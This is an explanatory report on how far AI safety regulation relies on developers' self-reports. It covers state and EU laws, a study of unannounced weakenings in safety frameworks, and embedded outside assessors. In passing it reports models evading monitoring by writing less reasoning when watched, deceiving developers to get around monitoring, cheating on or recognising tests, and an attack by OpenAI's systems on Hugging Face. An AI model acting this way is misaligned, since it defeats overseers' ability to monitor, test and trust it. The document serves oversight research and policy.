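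凤凰网科技 also reports that Google and OpenAI found their newest models harder to monitor than earlier ones, and that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

A "don't know" that persists for years is therefore less suspicious when it concerns a model's hidden behaviour than when it concerns a missing access list. A developer could study its models' hidden behaviour for five years and end up less certain than when it started, because the models had changed faster than the methods for examining them.

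### What customers do with a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers type and what the model replies, if it keeps the logs and its contracts let it read them. It can search for signs of misuse and close accounts. It may also know who its customers are, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted people and organisations. But the developer cannot see what customers do with the replies. If an analyst in a defence ministry asks for a summary of reports about a bridge, the ministry might be planning an air strike or a food delivery, and the request could be the same in either case.

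The developer sees even less when a customer runs the model on the customer's own secure network. Only the customer can say what happened, and secrecy rules may forbid disclosure. A chief executive who says "I don't know" about a military operation could well be telling the truth.

But the developer helped to create this ignorance when it agreed to the terms of the sale. It could have asked for a summary of uses, a right to question the customer after an incident, or an inspector with a security clearance. If the customer had refused, the developer could have turned down the contract or accepted that it would not know. Assessors should therefore ask what access the developer requested before it signed, which it can answer from its records.

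## Self-attestation in AI safety frameworks and the laws behind them

Developers first published their frontier safety frameworks voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union has a code of practice that many of the same companies have signed. All four rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. They differ in who checks the report and whether the developer must investigate before writing it.

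### What each text requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework covering their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

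SB 53 does not require anyone to check these statements before or after publication. Earlier drafts came closer to requiring such checks. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) scored an August 2025 version that required developers to keep audit reports for five years, but the enacted law does not mention auditors. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the internal-use assessments confidential.

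Whether SB 53 covers a company also depends partly on what the company reports, since outsiders usually can't measure how much computing power a training run used. The law requires the state's technology department to consider this when it recommends changes to the definitions, and to aim for definitions that others can verify.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive reports, charge developers for its costs and write further rules. The legislature had first passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according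 to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept an independent audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. From then on, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and state officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

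The European text is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

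A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its full framework, and a report on each new model by the time the model goes on sale. The report must include all relevant test results and the conditions under which the developer's case for safety would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge some of the evidence themselves. The public gets at most a summary of the framework and reports.

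| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipients | Public, emergency office | Public, new state office | Public, emergency agency, attorney general | AI Office |
| Who checks | Attorney general can sue | State office reviews incident reports, attorney general can sue | Yearly auditor, attorney general can sue | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
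| Honest mistake excused? | If reasonable | If reasonable | If reasonable | If not negligent |
| Must the developer test its models? | As its framework promises | As its framework promises | As its framework promises | Yes |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

No one could have broken the New York or Illinois rules yet. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026, but members of the public cannot recover the penalties themselves. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

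### When an honest mistake is an excuse

The three state laws contain almost the same clause. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and a large developer must not make one about how it follows its framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". California's legislators added that exemption by amendment.

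The exemption requires a statement to be both in good faith and reasonable. If a policy officer writes that only a few employees can copy the model's weights, and believes it, the statement is in good faith. But a court could well find it unreasonable if the officer never asked the security team for the access list. A developer that reports finding no hidden goal after extensive testing has a much better defence, even if the model turns out to have one, because no available method could have settled the question. The laws do not define "reasonable", so courts will have to decide how much checking a developer must do.

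This is stricter than the False Claims Act, under which defence contractors settled over inflated cybersecurity scores. The Act applies only if a contractor was at least reckless about the truth, whereas an AI developer can lose the exemption through ordinary carelessness.

The exemption also covers only statements. Each state law separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no exception for good faith. If a developer promises to test a model every month, misses one month without noticing and reports full compliance, it might escape a penalty for the report but still owe one for the missed test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) caution in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as violating a framework under the Californian law remains unclear.

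A regulator first has to learn that something is wrong. California protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. Whistleblowers are useful when a company withholds what it knows, because someone inside knows the truth. They help much less when nobody ran the relevant test. An employee can then report only that the test wasn't run, which is a violation only if the developer committed to it in its framework.

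In Europe, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines when a provider "intentionally or negligently" breaks its duties or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request. A provider that did not know its answer was wrong can therefore still be fined if a careful company would have known. A company with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

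### Why a penalty for lying can discourage testing

A penalty for false statements gives a company that knows the truth a reason to tell it, but it can discourage a company that doesn't know the truth from finding out.

Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that would delay a launch, at a cost of $50 million. If the company can lie freely about the result, testing costs it only $2 million. If the penalty for lying is heavy enough to keep it honest, testing costs an average of 2 + 0.2 × 50 = $12 million. Skipping the test costs nothing in either case, provided the company can then truthfully say it has seen no evidence of the danger. The penalty for lying therefore increases what the company saves by not testing from $2 million to $12 million. Testing would be cheaper only if the expected penalty for not testing were more than $12 million.

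Real developers have other reasons to test, such as wanting to prevent a disaster or reassure customers. A court might also find it misleading for a developer to report "no evidence of danger" without having looked for any. But a company that runs a weak test can defend that statement more easily while learning almost nothing about the danger.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises a related worry, that the safest course for a company is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 partly prevents this by making the summaries compulsory. But the summaries cover the assessments that developers carry out under their own frameworks, so a framework that promises little testing leads to a short, truthful summary.

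Incident reporting has the same weakness. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. All three states' lists of incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which the developer can report only if it detects the deception.

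Illinois will make developers learn more, but only about their own conduct. An auditor who compares the promised tests with the company's files could discover that staff skipped one, and the developer would then have to publish the finding, with any permitted redactions. Such an audit deals well with missing records and poor communication between teams. But it measures compliance, so a developer could pass by carrying out the promised tests even if they are too weak to detect anything.

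The EU is the only one of the four that directly requires developers to investigate their models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Article 55(1) of the AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. The Code specifies that signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and keep monitoring a model after release. At least once a year, they must also check whether they have followed their own framework and record any failures and the reasons for them.

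Samwald and colleagues also note that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it, so their text requires developers to start tracking such information beforehand. A developer that still lacks some of the facts must say so for its report to be complete, whereas WHO's old questionnaire gave countries no points for answering "Not Known".

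A developer can comply fully with the Code without learning whether its model has a hidden goal, because the Code cannot require knowledge that nobody has. The Code deals with this by requiring a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code does not specify its size, so the developer proposes a figure and the AI Office must decide whether to accept it.

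### What the frameworks promise

In the American states, a developer's duty to test depends on what it has written in its framework. Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

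The frameworks provided for little independent oversight, even inside the company. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. For major decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A regulator can hardly enforce such wording, because a developer that says it may consider a pause complies whether or not it pauses, and probably even if it never discusses one.

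These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The comparison with nuclear power also sets a high standard for a field where many of the methods are new. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping developers improve their own risk management than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

The scores are also going out of date. At least six of the twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have published new versions since the start of 2026.

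### Changes that developers do not point out

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much a reader could learn about such changes from the developers' own explanations. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve frameworks and their accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including those that first appeared in the later version.

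A change counted as material if it altered one of six things: what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change, it was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

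- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not mention 27. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 67% (58 of 86) on a strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 31% (27 of 86) on a lenient count, which includes only those it did not mention.

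| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
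| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | | **392** | **64%** | **30%** |

The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of any of those revisions, so they have no rate. Leaving them out makes the overall figure look better than the industry's record.

The strict rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments. Accounts that listed changes one by one left 61% of changes unidentified, compared with 70% for prose announcements, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Longer accounts were not clearly more complete, but accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out.

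The best account of a revision was a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the large one from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found five material changes, all visible in the markup. Readers with only the developer's written explanations would have missed two of them.

### Weaker commitments, less often announced

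Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a different or non-binding text. That share falls to 48% when the 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes. By Zhu's counts, about 43% of the commitments in the older versions had become weaker or gone by the next version, 14% had become stronger, and the rest survived without material change.

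Some of the changes make a developer's compliance harder to check. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. The next version compared it only with "historical rates", though the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have tried to establish whether research had doubled in speed, but the new wording gives no figure or dates to measure against.

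Commitments to outside verification also weakened. OpenAI's first framework committed the company to continue enabling outside research and government access. Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document and didn't mention this in its account of version 3.0.

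Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Someone who relied on the developers' accounts would still have seen that most changes were weakenings. Developers identified 57 weakenings and 26 strengthenings, so weakenings made up 69% of the changes they identified, compared with a true share of 78%.

Structural secrecy, where no one in an organisation has all the information, is a more plausible explanation for these gaps than inability. The developer has both versions of its framework, and software can compare them in seconds. But the people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments that changed. Zhu thinks this fits the many partial announcements. It would also explain why developers failed to mention so many improvements, which they had good reason to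 advertise.

But structural secrecy does not explain why weakenings go unmentioned more often, whereas decoupling predicts that an organisation will present itself favourably to outsiders. Zhu favours decoupling as the explanation for the asymmetry, without inferring any intent to hide.

A more mundane possible explanation is that people describing a new document tend to write about what is in it and forget what was removed. Removals were among the changes developers missed most often, with 74% unidentified. But if this explanation were sufficient, new commitments should have been the easiest to notice, and developers failed to identify 62% of them. Neither theory accounts for the whole pattern. The study also compares documents only with other documents, so it cannot test the central claim of decoupling, that daily practice differs from published policy.

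The asymmetry itself is not certain. It appeared in seven of the eight pairs, but if direction made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about 7% of the time. Zhu's significance test gives a stronger result, but it treats every change as independent, and a single team probably wrote about dozens of them at once. Two Anthropic revisions supply 42% of the changes.

Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the coding rules and knew the hypothesis. Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the reliability checks. Their maker, Anthropic, is the developer with the most changes in the study. Zhu decided the disputed cases and published the data so that others can check them. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items. They agreed well on whether a commitment had weakened, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change fell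 below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Most of that disagreement was about whether changes were announced or partially announced. The last round of checks also reclassified 84 changes from silent to partially announced, leaving only 118 silent, so the lenient rate of 30%, which counts only silent changes, could easily have been much higher. The strict rate is steadier because it counts both silent and partially announced changes, and the other two models' codes would have lowered it by only three to six points on the sample. Nobody has done a similar study of, say, aviation manuals, so there is no way to tell whether a strict rate of 64% is unusual.

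Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to their frameworks and the direction of each. The proposal does not depend on the exact percentages. The state laws require a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a developer can satisfy either with a general account of its reasons. A redline would meet Zhu's requirement, although it does not show which edits matter. Developers could not claim ignorance, because they already have the information they would need to report.

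### The case for self-attestation

One practical reason governments relied so heavily on developers' own statements was speed. The EU Code gives a signatory two days to report an incident in which its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and in that time the developer may be the only one who knows the model was involved. Reports on new models are due by the day of release. An annual audit, as in Illinois, may examine the paperwork for a model the company has already replaced.

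Developers also have security reasons to keep some details confidential. A full account of how a company protects its weights would help someone trying to steal them, and a detailed test for dangerous biological knowledge might itself contain some. The state laws therefore let developers redact what they publish if they keep the original for five years and, where they safely can, describe the kind of material they removed. Confidentiality is a good argument against publishing everything but a weaker one against outside audits, because the Illinois law lets a company require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no notes away.

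The most persuasive argument for these laws is that they made developers' promises legally binding. Before 2026, a developer in California that ignored its own framework risked little more than bad publicity, but now it can be fined. The state did not have to decide which tests a fast-changing technology needs, and because the documents are public, researchers can score them and compare versions.

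The danger is that companies respond by promising less, but Zhu's data show no sign of this so far. In revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in revisions completed afterwards, though a dozen revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. The share of changes that developers did not fully identify rose from 60% to 67%, so the duty to publish a justification has not visibly made revisions easier to follow.

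Lastly, few people outside the companies know how to assess an advanced model. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators had to amend the bill to clarify who would qualify as an auditor and how to protect company secrets, and that they delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The Pentagon worried about a shortage too, but it had some 39,000 contractors to certify, while the Illinois audit will apply to perhaps a dozen companies, each with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies can afford scarce experts, although many of those experts already work for them.

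## Outside checks on what AI developers report

Illinois will not require audits of large AI developers until 2028, but in the second half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. Assessors who can talk to several teams and read internal files may find errors that no single employee could notice. Such errors can last a long time. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

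### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

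When METR reviewed the company's February risk report that spring, the company kept a veto but did not use it or redact anything. It also let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed with four assessors in November. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible if the finding would help an attacker, but it leaves the company's old claim uncorrected until the finding is published.

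| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, no company veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine control over them, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Access to selected records and versions of the model from that run |
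| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What a model's internal workings reveal during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Most of this work examines models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

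OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the programme falls well short of that. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact it but are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported concerns that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

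Apollo's agreement also makes an outside assessment depend partly on self-attestation. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody ran a promised test, and Apollo found no records to confirm this, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI attested to it.

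Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something. Readers can learn more from such a refusal than from a blank on an ordinary questionnaire, because they know that someone asked and that OpenAI could have found out the answer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* similarly promises to report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models applies whether the results are good or bad, so readers can infer nothing from their absence. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the public will not see results for models that may already be in use inside the company.

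### Corrections to Anthropic's own account

METR has already found errors in Anthropic's reports. It objected that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR (2026) then published two reviews, one of the original risk report and one of the corrected version it expected from Anthropic. Publishing both keeps the error on record, which a single revised document would not do.

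METR found another discrepancy because it could read the private version of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of slightly under two times. The company thought this figure was probably too high, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a doubling and how unsure the company was.

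METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held some fifteen interviews. They put the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmark behind this estimate gave a ratio of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

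These ranges suggest that more access would not answer every question. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. But much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. An assessor can correct a company that has misreported what it knows, but may be no better than the company at answering a question that nobody has a good method for.

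Readers cannot check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not only the categories in its October announcement. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers.

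When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the redacted material, Anthropic refused. Its head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The public now has to trust METR rather than Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR sells no AI models. A second assessor, most obviously UK AISI, could improve this further by reading the redacted passages and stating only whether they support the conclusions. Heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text says so.

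### Tests that need no answer from the developer

Outsiders can answer some questions by testing the product themselves, without relying on the developer's account. For example, a security company could give the same tasks to every developer's public models and publish how often each model cheated. The results would cover even developers that had never measured cheating.

Such tests could also expose claims that are too broad. If one of a developer's models cheated in 1% of runs and another in 50%, the statement "our models rarely cheat" would be true only of the first.

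The rates would be higher than in ordinary work if the testers chose tasks that make cheating tempting. They would be too low if a model recognised the tests and behaved better, or if it cheated in a way that the tests did not detect.

Outside tests also miss anything outsiders can't reach, such as a model that only the developer's staff use, or a safeguard that staff switched off for a month. Publishing the results gives developers a reason to game the tests. A developer that learns the tasks can train a model to behave well on them without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The testers could limit this by replacing some tasks each round and keeping the new ones secret, though scores from different rounds would then be harder to compare.

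### Records that outsiders can verify

Evidence-bound reporting would attach each statement in a safety report to a record that someone else can check. The techniques it needs are already used elsewhere. For example, phones check an update's digital signature before installing it, so that they can reject altered updates.

A developer would first compute a hash of the model, a short string derived from its file. Changing even one of the model's billions of numerical weights produces a different hash, but the hash does not reveal the weights, so the developer can publish it safely. The test would then run in a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor would sign a statement containing the test result and the hashes of the model and the test. A regulator could check the signature and compare the model's hash with that of the product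 on sale.

| Record | What it can expose | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed result | Someone changed the result after signing | The signer recorded a false result to begin with |
| Hash of the tested model | The company released a different model | The tools or instructions around the model changed |
| Statement from secure hardware | Someone ran a different test, or none | The test was too easy, or the company published only its best run |

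The hashes would have to cover more than the model. OpenAI says an AI agent's performance also depends on its environment and on the software that controls how it uses tools and recovers from mistakes. The guarantee also relies on the chip maker and on nobody tampering with the machine, which may belong to the developer being examined.

An authentic record can still be misleading. Suppose a dangerous model passes an unreliable test 10% of the time. A developer that runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9²⁰), and could publish only that run with a valid signature. A numbered log of every run would show the failed runs. But a clean result, even if signed and logged, means little if the test could not have detected the problem.

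Such records would be most useful for catching mistakes made between a test and the report on it. Anthropic, for example, wrote that testers had attacked its whole monitoring system when they had attacked only one component. A signed list of what they attacked would have let anyone who compared it with the report see the error. But using such records in AI safety reports generally is still a proposal, and its effect on accuracy is unknown.

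### Repairs to the questionnaire

Outside assessors also rely on questionnaires. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" before the company released GPT-5 in 2025. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A careless answer on such a form could therefore weaken a competently run test.

One fix is to offer "don't know" on every question and require a reason for choosing it. The options might be "no record exists", "a record exists but I cannot see it", "no reliable method exists" and "we prefer not to say". A company can fix the first two problems before the next round, but the third may remain for years.

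Respondents could also state whether each answer came from a count, an estimate, a written policy or somebody's memory. A developer reporting that "about 40 people can copy the weights" would then note whether anyone had counted them.

A confidence level is useful only if the sender later checks some answers. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, could also work here. The respondent states a probability p that the answer is "yes", and the penalty is (p − x)², where x is 1 if a check finds that the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Suppose a policy officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the company restricts access to its weights. Claiming certainty gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Reporting 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and any other figure gives a higher expected penalty. But if a confident "yes" wins a contract, the penalty has to be large enough to matter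 compared with the profit.

Outside assessors can check a company's answers by examining a random sample of them. If a company gives 50 answers, five of them false, and an assessor examines ten, the chance of finding at least one false answer is about 69%. A company that lies in only one answer has a 20% chance of being caught, so the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter it.

| Repair | Evidence so far |
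|---|---|
| Explicit "don't know" | Tested in polls of individuals, where it cut answers about invented laws from about a third to a tenth |
| Required reason for "don't know" | Proposal only |
| Source of each answer | Indirect: in METR's trial, developers' time logs revealed a slowdown that their overall impressions missed |
| Confidence level with a scored penalty | Proposal only for compliance forms |
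| Random follow-up | Tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat, but together with changes to who chose and paid them |
| Clearer conditions for each answer | Supported by WHO's redesigned health questionnaire, though other things changed at the same time |

### Regulators, cost and the supply of assessors

A company that invites outside assessors can usually end their access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that comparable ties would generally disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment and was willing to publish conclusions that differ from Anthropic's, but an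 assessor with weaker ties to the company might have written something different.

Evidence from another industry suggests that regulators make voluntary promises more reliable. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that had committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

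Short and Toffel did not assign surveillance at random, and air inspectors had a clearer idea of what to look for than anyone examining an AI model. Still, the results suggest that embedded assessors would work better alongside a regulator than in place of one, and that the developers most in need of reform may be the least likely to change because they promised to. The EU's AI Office, which can demand information and access to models, could provide some of the regulatory surveillance.

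Cost is a weaker objection here than it was for the Pentagon's suspended certification programme, which covered many small companies. If six assessors each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $3 million, or 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue above which the American state laws impose their main duties. For the richest developers, the expense would be negligible. However, the developer should not control the money or choose an assessor because it expects a lenient report.

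The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would let a small team check several companies and leave its experts more time for interviews and unfamiliar problems.

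Developers compete for the same experts. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it one of its four assessors, and that Goodfire declined to sell. To stop developers from choosing their own assessors, a regulator could assign them from a common pool and pay them from a levy on developers. But so few organisations are qualified that the same handful would assess every developer, and any blind spot they shared would affect the whole industry.
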